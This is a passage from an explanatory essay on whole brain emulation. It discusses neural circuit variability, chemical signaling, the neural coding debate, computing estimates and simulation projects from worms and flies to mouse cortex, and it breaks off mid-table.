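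To decide which model circuits worked, Prinz and colleagues measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. A circuit passed if every feature was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average, and 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%, did. They included all 150 combinations of the model neurons, and six of the seven synapses varied across their full range of strengths. The seventh nearly always had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters.

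This result supports functional replacement, because an engineer needs only one of the hundreds of thousands of ways to build the model circuit. A copy might also work even if some of its measurements were wrong by a large factor, but nearly 98% of the combinations failed, so the values have to work together. Someone who measured each synapse in a different animal and combined the averages could easily get a circuit that did not work.

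Some of the failures depended on details that a wiring diagram leaves out. Prinz and colleagues found circuits with identical synapse strengths that produced completely different rhythms because their neurons had different ion channels. The pacemaker neurons signal to two groups of neurons through a fast chemical transmitter and a slow one. In two other circuits, these groups fired in the wrong order because the group that should have fired first received most of its input through the slow transmitter.

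Circuits that behave alike under normal conditions may also respond differently to a modulator. Prinz and colleagues noted that far fewer of their models might pass if they also had to work properly under modulators. The title of a later study, *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation and modulation*, gives this some support. A copied brain could therefore pass every test while calm and rested but malfunction under stress, when its hormones changed.

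Living circuits can partly correct such errors. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, wrote that theory and experiment indicated that neurons adjust their own ion channels and synapses to maintain a target level of activity. Prinz and Marder, in *Coupling a model neuron to a rhythmic biological circuit*, observed something similar when they connected a computer-simulated neuron to a living lobster circuit. The extra neuron slowed the rhythm, and over several hours the living part sped up in response. If a brain emulation included these adjustments, it might correct some of its own measurement errors. But its builders would have to know the rules of adjustment, and restoring a circuit's normal level of activity would not necessarily restore a particular person's memories.

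The model is limited evidence. Prinz and colleagues called it semi-realistic, and it showed that very different circuits could produce the rhythm, not that lobsters differ that much. They did cite measurements in which some membrane currents in the same identified neuron were several times larger in one animal than in another. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich, who had worked on the San Diego electronic neurons, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the question remained open.

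If the variation is real, it matters where the errors are. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* repeated the exercise with 100 different versions of a modified pyloric model. The rhythm survived changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own ion channels, which a map of neurons and synapses does not record.

### The worm's other networks

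In 1998 Bostrom acknowledged "some limited amount" of communication between nerve cells without synapses. In the worm *C. elegans*, such communication is more extensive than that phrase suggests. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) maps two kinds of chemical signaling that occur mostly outside the worm's synaptic wiring. One uses monoamines, such as dopamine and serotonin, and the other uses neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids.

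Bentley and colleagues worked from data on which genes are active in which neurons. If one neuron has the genes to make a substance and another has the genes for its receptor, the first may be able to signal to the second even if they never touch. The monoamine network was star-shaped, with a few neurons sending signals to many others. The study covered only some of the neuropeptides. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues later published a map devoted to them in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023).

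Maps based on gene activity show which cells could receive a signal, but not how much of it arrives or how the receiving cell responds. Even so, they support Ray's description of the brain better than Bostrom's. *Family of FLP Peptides in Caenorhabditis elegans and Related Nematodes* likewise notes that the worm's wiring diagram captures a large part of the network's activity but underestimates its complexity, because hormones and peptides act at a distance. According to the review *Caenorhabditis elegans in neuroscience*, neurons release several neuropeptides along with their ordinary transmitters, and particular pairings of the two recur in both vertebrates and invertebrates, so other animals resemble the worm in at least this respect.

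### Little computing, many measurements

Slow chemical signals can be important and still take little computing power, because a program does not have to update them often. The table below gives a rough estimate for a human brain. It assumes that there are 100 signaling substances and that each neuron or synapse responds to ten of them. The first row divides the brain into about a billion blocks, each a tenth of a millimeter wide, and tracks every substance in every block.

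| What the program tracks | Number of items | Substances | Updates per second | Operations per update | Ops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrations in each block | 10^9 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 2 × 10^13 |
| Response of each neuron | 10^11 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10^14 |
| Response of each synapse | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10^16 |

The concentrations and the neurons' responses together add about 1% to Merkle's 10^16. If every synapse also has its own response, the total doubles, which delays hardware parity by 12 to 18 months at Bostrom's rates. Updating the synapses ten times a second would multiply Merkle's figure by about 11 and delay parity by three and a half to five years.

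These numbers depend on the assumption that the signals are diffuse. Blocks a tenth as wide would be a thousand times as numerous, and even at the same ten updates a second they would need 2 × 10^16 ops. So the signals that need the most computing are the ones Ray placed in between, which reach only a few nearby cells, rather than the hormones and gases that make his case vivid. The estimate also assumes that a short rule can describe a cell's response. If the program had to simulate the reactions inside the cell that produce the response, the total would be much closer to the 10^25 ops that Sandberg and Bostrom gave for tracking metabolism.

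Bostrom also wrote that the balance of neurotransmitters is crucial to a working brain but has "an insignificant information content compared to the synaptic structure". He gave no calculation, but the assumptions above allow one. At one byte each, the concentrations of 100 substances in a billion blocks take up 10^11 bytes. His 5 × 10^14 synapses, at the one byte each that he thought reasonable, take up 5,000 times as much. Concentrations also change whenever a person falls asleep or drinks coffee, yet the person's memories survive, so typical values might be enough for a copy.

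Bostrom mentioned receptors in the same note, but his claim is about the balance of transmitters, not about how many receptors of each type a cell has or where they are. If each synapse needs ten extra numbers to describe its responses to ten substances, the chemical information is ten times the size of the one-byte synapse strengths. Nobody knows whether a copy would need all of it, since many of the numbers may be predictable from the type of cell.

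Learning how each type of cell responds would take a huge amount of laboratory work, even though the results would fit on a cheap memory card. If there are 1,000 types of neuron, and each of 100 substances might change any of ten properties in each type, a full survey would require a million measurements. At ten numbers per measurement and four bytes per number, the results would take up 40 million bytes. Laboratories that finished 1,000 measurements a day would need almost three years.

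But modulators can alter one another's effects, and 100 substances make 4,950 pairs. Testing every pair on every property of every type of neuron would take nearly 50 million measurements, or about 136 years at the same pace. If the pace doubled every year, as Kurzweil said scanning capacity did, the work would take a little over seven years. Such rapid growth is doubtful, because a scanner records tissue as it is, while each of these measurements requires someone to apply a chemical to a living cell and observe the effect.

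The designers of a program that only has to do a person's job could skip these measurements. The program might need some way to switch between alertness and rest, or to learn faster when something important happens, but they could choose any mechanism that worked. Someone copying a particular brain would have to find out which mechanisms it uses, and would probably also need to measure some of its cells if people's neurons vary as much as lobsters' seem to.

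## Recordings of neural activity and the unknown neural code

Anyone building a copy of a brain would also have to decide how accurately it must reproduce the original neurons' impulses. That depends on the neural code, which neuroscientists argued about throughout the 1990s. One impulse from a neuron looks much like the next, so the information must lie in when impulses occur and which cells fire them. Some researchers thought only the firing rate mattered, while others thought the exact time of each impulse carried information, or that neurons fired in synchrony to mark their signals as belonging together.

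### One impulse train, several messages

The table shows three imaginary neurons over a tenth of a second, divided into ten slots of 10 milliseconds. A 1 stands for an impulse.

| Neuron | Impulses in successive slots | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 30 per second |
| B | 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 30 per second |
| C | 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 30 per second |

Under a rate code, all three neurons send the same message, because each fires three times. Under a timing code, A and C send different messages, because their impulses form two different patterns out of the 120 possible with three impulses in ten slots. Under a synchrony code, A and B are responding to parts of one object and C to another.

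A timing code can carry far more information than a rate code. If a neuron can fire up to 200 times a second, roughly the upper limit for the cortex, it can fire between 0 and 20 times in a tenth of a second. A rate code uses only that count, and 21 possible values can carry 4.4 bits. If the neuron fires ten times in the same period, and each impulse can fall in any of 100 slots of one millisecond, there are about 17 trillion possible patterns, which can carry 44 bits. Bostrom allowed 5 bits for each of 100 signals a second, or 50 bits in a tenth of a second, about what a timing code accurate to a millisecond would carry. With a pure rate code, his method would give about a tenth of his total.

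The extra capacity is useful only if a neuron can repeat a pattern and the receiving cells can tell it from others.

### Why cortical neurons fire irregularly

Neurons in the cortex fire at very uneven intervals, and the intervals change even when an experimenter repeats the same stimulus. Softky and Koch (1993), in *The Highly Irregular Firing of Cortical Cells Is Inconsistent with Temporal Integration*, measured this irregularity in recordings from about 250 neurons in the visual cortex of awake macaques. They divided the standard deviation of the intervals by the mean, which gives 0 for a perfectly regular neuron and 1 for one that fires at random, and found values close to 1 for nearly all the cells.

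A neuron that only adds up many inputs should not behave this way. Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Noise, neural codes and cortical organization*, explained why by imagining a Geiger counter that clicks once every 40 radioactive decays. The decays come at random, but the clicks are regular because the long and short waits between them average out. For a counter that needs n random events per click, Softky and Koch's ratio is 1/√n, or 0.16 when n is 40.

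Softky and Koch's simulated neurons, a simple adding neuron and a detailed model of a cat's pyramidal cell, also fired far too regularly at high rates. The detailed model matched the monkeys' neurons only when its outer dendrites had strong, fast electrical currents, which made the cell respond to inputs that arrived within about a millisecond of each other. Such a cell could pass on precisely timed messages, but Softky and Koch were trying to explain the irregularity and said they did not directly address whether timing carries information.

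Shadlen and Newsome preferred an explanation in which excitation and inhibition nearly cancel. The cell's voltage then wanders up and down at random, and the cell fires whenever it happens to reach the threshold. They compared the possibilities by simulating a neuron with 300 excitatory inputs, each firing about 100 times a second, that had to fire at about the same rate itself:

- A cell that counted 300 input impulses before firing was regular, unlike real cortical neurons.
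- A cell that fired when 35 inputs arrived in the same millisecond was irregular. However, the effect of each input had to fade in under half a millisecond, while in real cells it takes roughly 8 to 20.
- A cell with 150 inhibitory inputs as well, each twice as strong as an excitatory one, was irregular even when the effects of its inputs lasted a realistic time.

The coincidence detector and the balanced cell both fit the recordings, so irregular firing alone can't show which model is correct. The coincidence detector's output impulses follow the timing of particular inputs to the millisecond, while in the balanced cell only the input and output rates are related. Shadlen and Newsome considered the coincidence detector's short memory a fatal flaw. Their own model, the balanced cell, needs inhibition to offset excitation, but excitatory synapses outnumber inhibitory ones by about six to one.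 They suggested that inhibitory synapses are stronger and more reliable, but conceded that the data were inconclusive.

If impulse times are random, the brain has to average over many cells. A neuron that fires randomly at 100 impulses a second produces one impulse in 10 milliseconds, give or take one, so its rate can hardly be estimated from that count. A hundred such neurons produce 100 impulses, give or take 10, which gives the rate to within about 10%. Averaging works less well if the neurons vary together, but Shadlen and Newsome (1998), in *The Variable Discharge of Cortical Neurons*, calculated that cells could share many of their inputs and still vary almost independently. They proposed that groups of 50 to 100 neurons represent quantities by their firing rates.

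They also showed a recording from a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex, made while the monkey watched the same two-second pattern of moving dots 210 times. The firing rate rose and fell between about 15 and 220 impulses a second in much the same way each time, and it could change within 10 milliseconds. But the individual impulses came at different times from one trial to the next. In one of the most consistent stretches, the average interval between impulses was 7.35 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 5.28, a ratio of 0.72. This is good evidence that the dots controlled the cell's rate much more closely than the time of each impulse. The times could still have been meaningful, because they might have reflected something else that changed between trials, such as the activity of neighboring cells.

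A rate code would make functional replacement easier. If 100 neurons jointly carry one number, a brain of 100 billion neurons has a billion groups. Updating each group 100 times a second takes 10^11 updates per second, so Moravec's 10^14 operations per second would allow 1,000 instructions per update. That might be enough, because Shadlen and Newsome's model implied that single neurons do something close to averaging, although their argument covers only the cortex.

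### Evidence for precise timing

Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, tested whether a cortical neuron can time its impulses precisely. They used drugs to block synaptic signals in slices of rat cortex and injected current into one cell at a time. With a steady current lasting 0.9 seconds, the first impulse came at nearly the same moment on every trial, but small differences accumulated until the timing of the last impulse varied by about 31 milliseconds. When they repeated a current that fluctuated as synaptic input does, the cells reproduced nearly all their impulses to within a millisecond.

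The mechanism that generates impulses is therefore not very noisy. This is consistent with the view of Shadlen and Newsome, who attributed the irregularity to the input. Their balanced neuron also follows a fixed rule and would fire the same way again if it received identical input. Mainen and Sejnowski had not tested the synapses, which can fail to transmit a signal, and they acknowledged that precise timing in a slice did not prove that the brain uses it.

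The experiments in *Input synchrony and the irregular firing of cortical neurons* (1998) challenge the balanced model more directly. The researchers injected neurons in brain slices with currents that imitated different kinds of synaptic input. The cells fired as irregularly as they do in a waking brain when the currents represented synchronized inputs, but not when they represented independent ones. The review *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* adds that Shadlen and Newsome's model predicts small voltage fluctuations, while recordings in living animals showed quiet periods interrupted by large, brief jumps. One would expect such jumps if many inputs arrived together. Still, synchronized inputs need not carry a message, because cells with shared connections tend to fire together anyway.

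### Singer's synchrony hypothesis

Wolf Singer and his colleagues in Frankfurt thought that synchrony did carry information, and proposed it as the solution to the binding problem, which Horgan called the Humpty Dumpty dilemma. The brain has far too few neurons to have a separate cell for every combination of features. In 1981 Christoph von der Malsburg had suggested that a neuron sends two signals at once. Its firing rate indicates how well the stimulus matches the feature it detects, and its synchrony with other cells indicates which object the feature belongs to.

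Gray and Singer (1989), in *Stimulus-specific neuronal oscillations in orientation columns of cat visual cortex*, reported that neurons responding to a bar of light tended to fire in a rhythm of about 40 cycles a second. Gray, König, Engel and colleagues (1989), in *Oscillatory responses in cat visual cortex exhibit inter-columnar synchronization which reflects global stimulus properties*, then looked for synchrony between separate sites. The most striking result, described by Shadlen and Movshon (1999) in *Synchrony Unbound*, came from sites about 7 millimeters apart. Synchrony was strongest when one long bar stimulated both sites, weaker with two separate but similar bars, and weakest when the bars moved in opposite directions. One would expect this order if synchrony marks the parts of a single object.

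Shadlen and Movshon objected that the hypothesis describes how the brain might signal that features belong together, but not how it determines which features do. They also doubted that a cortical neuron could detect the signal. Suppose a neuron has ten inputs, each firing at random ten times a second, and fires when at least four impulses arrive within 5 milliseconds. They calculated that this would happen by chance only about once a second, so the neuron's impulses would usually mean something. But they estimated that a real cortical neuron receives several hundred excitatory impulses for every one it sends. With 300 inputs at the same rate, an average of 15 impulses would arrive in any 5 milliseconds, and the neuron would detect chance coincidences constantly.

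The evidence from cats was also thin. The striking result came from two reported cases. Singer's group and a few others found rhythmic firing in about half their recordings, but most laboratories found it at only 2% to 5% of sites. The cats were under anesthesia, so they could not show whether they saw one object or two. Singer's group later found synchrony in awake monkeys, but did not have the monkeys report what they saw.

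*Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping* (2005) describes a broader test with partly hidden objects, in which synchrony depended little on whether features belonged together. *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* (2009), a review from Singer's laboratory, acknowledged that most of the evidence for codes based on synchrony and rhythm was still correlational. Roelfsema (2023) lists synchrony as one of several proposals for how the brain binds features, so the question was still open decades after the forecasts of the 1990s.

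### Copying without the "grand pattern"

Merkle thought someone copying a brain could ignore most of this. In his 1989 reply to Donaldson, he argued that a copy assembled region by region would have human abilities even if the brain's "grand pattern" remained mysterious.

According to Merkle, Donaldson had also argued that a computer's speed on one problem is a poor guide to its speed on another, since a machine designed for one task may be slow at a different one. Merkle answered that the brain shows what a device of a given complexity can do, and that a machine with a million times its capacity, designed for the same tasks, could do them a million times faster. He added that this assumes engineers can study the brain's design and borrow its good ideas. His estimate therefore mattered for AI only if people could copy the design or find another one that worked.

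The copying argument is sound if a region's function includes everything about its output that other regions respond to. Suppose neurons A and B in the table belong to different regions, and somebody replaces each region with a device that fires at the right rate but at the wrong moments. The copy works if the brain uses a rate code, but if the brain uses synchrony, the copy no longer indicates that A and B are responding to the same object. Testing each device's firing rate separately would not reveal this fault.

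Merkle could reply that the builder should reproduce the timing as well, to be safe. This is a good reply, because neurons that fire at the right moments also fire at the right rate and in the right synchrony. Mainen and Sejnowski's experiment supports it, since a cell that repeats its firing so reliably should be predictable given its input and a good enough model. Bostrom's tenfold allowance would cover the additional computing.

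Merkle was right that a builder copying a brain need not know what the impulses mean, but the builder would still have to know how each type of neuron converts its input into impulses. Softky and Koch disagreed with Shadlen and Newsome about this conversion. In a reply to Softky, Shadlen and Newsome (1995) wrote that whether irregular firing is noise or information depends on the rules of the conversion. A builder who mistook a coincidence detector for a cell that sums balanced excitation and inhibition would get the local function wrong, and correct connections would not fix the error.

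In 2009, after IBM researchers announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain, a writer named Schulman discussed on a blog of The New Atlantis which details a copy can omit. He pointed out that computers have layers, so a program can run on any processor that carries out its instructions, whatever the processor is made of. To emulate a mind, he argued, researchers would have to find the brain's basic working unit and determine which of its physical properties don't matter. He complained that the IBM simulation left out everything smaller than a neuron without justification.

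Schulman rejected a common objection to this comparison, that the brain may not divide neatly into layers. He reasoned that if a computer can reproduce the mind, some layered description of it must exist, and that without one, emulation is impossible. But such a description need not be convenient. Chip designers keep the voltages for 0 and 1 far apart so that small variations don't affect the program. Neurons did not have to evolve a similar separation between their signaling and their chemistry. If the two are badly entangled, a copy may have to include the chemistry, which would take far more computing.

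The dispute about coding is partly about the level below which detail can be ignored. If Shadlen and Newsome are right, a builder could work with the average firing rates of groups of neurons and treat most of the detail below that level as noise. A physicist who commented on Schulman's post similarly argued that neurons are too noisy for exact biological accuracy to matter. Schulman replied that small errors might average out or accumulate into large differences in behavior, and that nobody knew which.

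### Decoding and predicting activity

Researchers have since learned to extract useful information from recordings without settling the dispute. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of ALS, a disease that destroys motor neurons, could communicate at 62 words a minute by trying to speak. Electrodes in her cortex recorded neural activity, an artificial neural network converted it into probable speech sounds, and a language model turned the sounds into words. The system got about 24% of words wrong when using a vocabulary of 125,000 words. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, achieved 97.5% accuracy with 256 electrodes in a man with the same disease.

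Both systems used the amount of neural activity in intervals of about 20 milliseconds, so they did not need the exact time of each impulse. This is modest support for a rate code in the areas that control speech. The brain may still use finer timing, since a decoder can succeed with only part of the information that neurons use. During training, the researchers knew which sentences the patients were attempting, and the network learned from those examples to match activity to speech. The network identifies the words a person is trying to say, which is much easier than explaining how the brain chose them.

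Other researchers predict neural activity from what an animal sees. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues published a model of mouse visual cortex, trained on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching film clips. It predicted how neurons would respond to new videos, and it did the same for new mice after a little more training. It also predicted responses to kinds of images that were not in its training data, such as patterns of moving dots. But the recordings measured changes in calcium, which are too slow to show exactly when impulses occur. If the timing of impulses carries information, the model could not have learned that information from these recordings.

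A model can also predict neural activity accurately without explaining it. Schulman remarked that a perfect simulation of a falling apple would not necessarily have led Newton to his laws of motion. Similarly, a researcher can use the mouse model to find out what a neuron will probably do, but has to analyze the model further to find out why. This would not have mattered to Merkle, who wanted a machine that worked whether or not anybody understood it. But besides predicting responses to images, a model used in a working copy would have to supply signals that other regions could use, keep its errors from growing as those regions sent signals back, and change as the animal learned.

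## Attempts to simulate whole nervous systems

Since the 1990s researchers have tried to build working models of whole nervous systems or large parts of them. These projects test the doubts. If a team has a wiring diagram and a fast enough computer but its model still doesn't behave like the animal, the model is missing something else, such as the properties of the cells or the chemistry.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews this work in five species. Two of its co-authors, Philip Shiu and Anton Arkhipov, build such models themselves, so they know the field well but are not neutral about it.

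### The worm

John White and his colleagues published the wiring of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, after 15 years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory, too little for the job, so they printed electron microscope images of thin slices of worm and traced the neurons from slice to slice with colored pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between neurons. The map combined parts of several worms and showed which cells connect, but not how strongly one affects another or how each responds to its input.

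Modelers have had to guess many of those values. In 2005 a Japanese group simulated the worm's motor control and used machine learning to estimate the unmeasured values. OpenWorm, an open project that began in 2011, tried to simulate everything from ion channels to the moving body. Experimenters had recorded from only a few of the worm's ion channel types, so the project borrowed values from other species. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its simulated worm could crawl but could not react to its surroundings, because signals traveled only from the neurons to the body.

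BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does have sensory feedback. Its simulated worm zigzags toward a chemical attractant, with 136 detailed neurons driving 96 muscles. The researchers checked their model neurons against electrical recordings from five real ones and assigned properties to the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the correlations between the simulated neurons' activity roughly matched those in living worms. This match doesn't mean they found the real worm's synaptic strengths, because many different sets of strengths can produce the same activity, as the lobster models showed. The model also omits more than half of the worm's neurons and performs only one behavior.

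In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the responses of the others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not travel as the wiring diagram predicted, because some of them passed outside the synapses. This strongly supports Ray's view that chemical signaling matters, at least in worms. Yet Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included neuropeptides.

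Computers had been fast enough for decades and the wiring, though imperfect, was available, so the bottlenecks for the worm were cell properties and chemistry. But the failure to emulate the worm is stronger evidence that these measurements were missing than that they are hard to make. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed working out every neuron's response to its inputs by systematic stimulation, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. That is not a lot for a well-funded laboratory. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so the worm emulation may have remained unfinished partly because few people were working on it.

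Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms instead of simulating the cells. Their networks predicted neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Extending that to two minutes would take about 30 times as much data if the trend they found continues. No part of such a network corresponds to a synapse or a receptor, so it would be a poor way to find out which biological details a copy needs.

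### Blue Brain and the computing bound

IBM and the Swiss university EPFL launched the Blue Brain project in May 2005 under the neuroscientist Henry Markram. They planned to simulate, within two or three years, a column of rat cortex with 10,000 detailed neurons and 10 million to 100 million synapses. The simulation was to run in real time on a computer capable of 22.8 × 10^12 operations per second. Bostrom wrote in his October 2005 postscript that success would provide "hard evidence of an upper bound" on the computing power needed for human intelligence. He estimated that simulating a whole brain at this level of detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second.

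His figure seems to be too low by a factor of ten:

- Dividing 22.8 × 10^12 operations per second among 10,000 neurons gives 2.28 × 10^9 for each neuron.
- Multiplying by the 10^11 neurons that he used in 1998 gives 2.28 × 10^20.

Scaling by synapses also gives a higher figure than Bostrom's 2 × 10^19. He assumed 5 × 10^14 synapses in the brain, 5 million times as many as in a column with 100 million. That gives 1.1 × 10^20, or ten times more if the column has only 10 million. His figure would be about right for 10 billion neurons, so he may have been thinking of the cortex, which has about 16 billion. At his doubling times, the correction adds three to five years to his forecast.

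More seriously, the project did not establish an upper bound on the computing needed for intelligence. The 22.8 trillion operations per second were the computer's peak speed, not a measurement of what the column required. A simulated column could set such a bound only if it did what a real column does. Nobody knew what a column of rat cortex does, so the researchers could compare firing patterns but could not test whether their column had the same function.

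Blue Brain announced a first column in 2007 but published its main scientific account in *Cell* in 2015. Markram and colleagues described a model of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in roughly a third of a cubic millimeter of young rat cortex. Without a wiring map of that tissue, they filled the volume with computer-generated cells, put possible connections wherever an axon passed close to a dendrite, and removed enough of them to match measured densities.

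The project later used the same approach to model 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that this version's spontaneous activity was comparable to a living animal's and that its responses to simulated whisker movements matched recordings to within milliseconds. But the model represents a part of the cortex outside the main whisker area, and some of its data came from mice or older rats. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that its connections were only statistically realistic.

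His objection is serious for anyone who wants to copy a particular brain. Most of the neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 thought that long-term memories consist mainly of particular connections and their strengths. A column with the right number of synapses in statistically plausible places could fire like real cortex yet contain none of the rat's memories. Blue Brain was limited mainly by a lack of wiring data. The project also had to estimate many cell properties, but its computers could run far more neurons than anyone had mapped.

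### The Human Brain Project

Markram said in 2009 that scientists could build a model of the human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Commission began funding the Human Brain Project, which had a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade. The project's best-known goal was to simulate the human brain.

In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists signed an open letter to the Commission, and hundreds more added their names later. The project's leaders had just decided to remove much of cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought and behavior, from its core. The signers criticized the project's approach as narrow, objected to its management, asked for an independent review, and threatened to boycott the project. Peter Dayan, who directed a computational neuroscience unit in London, told reporters that trying to build a larger simulation of the human brain was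 radically premature.

The letter is more relevant than the testimony Horgan collected, because the neuroscientists who signed it were judging an actual plan to simulate a brain. However, many of them also had reason to worry about who would get the money, and much of the letter was about management, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many thought simulation was infeasible.

In 2015 a mediation panel agreed with much of the criticism of the Human Brain Project. The project changed its leadership and put more effort into brain atlases, databases and computing tools for other researchers. By the time it ended in 2023, it had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain and a shared research platform called EBRAINS, but not a simulated human brain. Blue Brain ended the following year.

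Markram's ten-year forecast was wrong. The project changed direction early, so it doesn't show how far a sustained attempt would have gotten, but the data for a faithful simulation did not exist. Nobody had mapped the synapses of more than a tiny piece of human brain or measured most of its cell types. Computing power would also have limited a simulation at Blue Brain's level of detail. The corrected estimate of the requirement, 2.28 × 10^20 operations per second, is nearly 200 times the speed of the fastest supercomputer of 2023.

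### A fly brain made of simple neurons

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the cells in electron microscope images, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a model of over 127,000 neurons. They used point neurons whose voltage rises or falls with each input, leaks away over time, and triggers an impulse at a threshold. The number of synapses between two cells set the strength of their connection. The sending cell's neurotransmitter, which other researchers' software had predicted, determined whether the connection excited or inhibited. Shiu and colleagues chose the one remaining number, a scale for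 the strength of all synapses, so that making the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second drove a motor neuron for the fly's feeding tube at about 80% of its maximum rate.

They then used the model to predict which neurons take part in feeding and in grooming the antennae. They compared the predictions with recordings from real flies and with experiments that silenced particular neurons or switched them on with light. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91% of 164 predictions were correct. The model also led to the discovery that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e inhibits feeding.

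The model's success in these tests is good evidence against the strongest versions of the doubts. It has no active dendrites or gap junctions, and it treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitatory transmitters. If a fly's brain depended on those details for everything it does, such a crude model should have failed.

But the tests were fairly easy. They concerned well-studied pathways from the senses to the muscles, and the model's one adjustable number had been set using sugar feeding. Unlike a living fly's neurons, the simulated ones are silent unless stimulated. The model also cannot represent hunger. Hungry flies tend to choose cooler places than well-fed ones, and a network whose connections and cells never change has no obvious way to reproduce that difference. A high score also means less if many of the correct predictions were that a neuron would have no effect.

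Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network of about 45,000 simplified neurons from partial wiring data on the fly's visual system. They assumed that the system's job was to detect motion, and trained the unknown properties of each cell type until the network detected motion well in film clips. The simulated neurons came to respond in ways that experimenters had already found in real flies, although the training used no recordings of neural activity. So when researchers know a circuit's wiring and what it is for, they can sometimes infer cell properties that nobody has measured. This supports Merkle's idea of working out what each region does and duplicating it. For most of the human brain, though, researchers have neither the wiring nor as clear an idea of the task.

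The bottlenecks in simulating the fly's whole nervous system are again cell properties and chemistry. A map of the wiring is available, and one graphics processor can simulate an insect-sized nervous system of simple neurons.

### The uploaded flies of 2026

On March 8, 2026, Michael Andregg, the chief executive of the startup Eon Systems, announced on X that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". The rest of his post, which appears in Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026), made the more modest claim that Eon had combined the FlyWire map with the simple neurons from the 2024 paper and used the result to control a body in a physics simulator. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company released code for the brain model but not for the new part, the link to the body.

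Andregg also claimed 91% behavioral accuracy. Shiu and colleagues got the same percentage right with a model that had no body. If he took the figure from their paper, it doesn't measure how well the simulated fly behaves.

Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross said that nobody had trained the fly to walk and that its behavior came from its biological circuits, according to NTV's *Bilim insanları bir sinek beynini gerçekten bilgisayara yükledi mi?* (2026). But the FlyWire map covers the brain and not the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the circuits that move the legs, so something other than the mapped wiring had to turn the brain's output into steps. NTV lists an existing fly-body simulator and separate research on coordinating body parts among the components. If these controlled the legs, lifelike walking is weak evidence that the brain model is accurate.

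Phonandroid reported that two neuroscientists who spoke to The Verge were unconvinced. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal said Eon's blog post was not enough to validate its claims. Alexander Bates of Harvard, a co-author of the 2024 paper, had expected a detailed account of the whole method.

By late 2025, as Zanichelli and colleagues report, the Janelia research campus and its partners had released a newer map that includes the nerve cord. It is the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,000 neurons. By September 2026 programmers were using it to play video games, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the source code of these demonstrations and concluded that most of the ones he could check did not run a full loop from sensation to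 movement. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration acknowledged that it was overtrained on one music track and did not work on others, and it made little use of what the fly saw. Mineault enjoyed the demonstrations but said bluntly that nobody had uploaded a fly.

### Mouse and human brains

Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years. Nobody has a wiring diagram of a whole mouse brain. The largest piece that researchers have reconstructed, which the MICrONS consortium described in 2025, is a cubic millimeter of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It has nearly as many neurons as a fly's brain, about 120,000, but ten times as many synapses.

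The MICrONS data combine wiring and activity from the same mouse, so modelers can check whether a simulation built from the wiring fires as the real cells did. The researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in the living animal, in 14 sessions of 80 minutes, before slicing and imaging the tissue. But the wiring map still has many errors. Software found 523 million synapses, but by January 2025 people had corrected only about 1,700 axons.

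Checks of this kind are useful because a model's neurons can fire at realistic rates even when its connections are wrong. In 2020, Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute built a model of a column of mouse visual cortex and adjusted it until its firing rates were realistic. A later study found that the electrical currents in the model's layers did not match those in real cortex, and the researchers had to change connection strengths and add feedback from other areas.

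In late 2025 Japanese researchers and the Allen Institute simulated the mouse's entire cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. Each second of activity took up to 32 seconds to compute. The researchers had no complete wiring map, so they had to infer most of the individual connections. Wiring data is the first thing missing for the mouse, but even with a full map, a simulation would still lack data on cells and chemistry, as in the fly.

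Human-scale simulations have the same problem in a more extreme form. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two:

| | Human cerebellum, 2021 | Whole human brain, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 68 billion | 86 billion |
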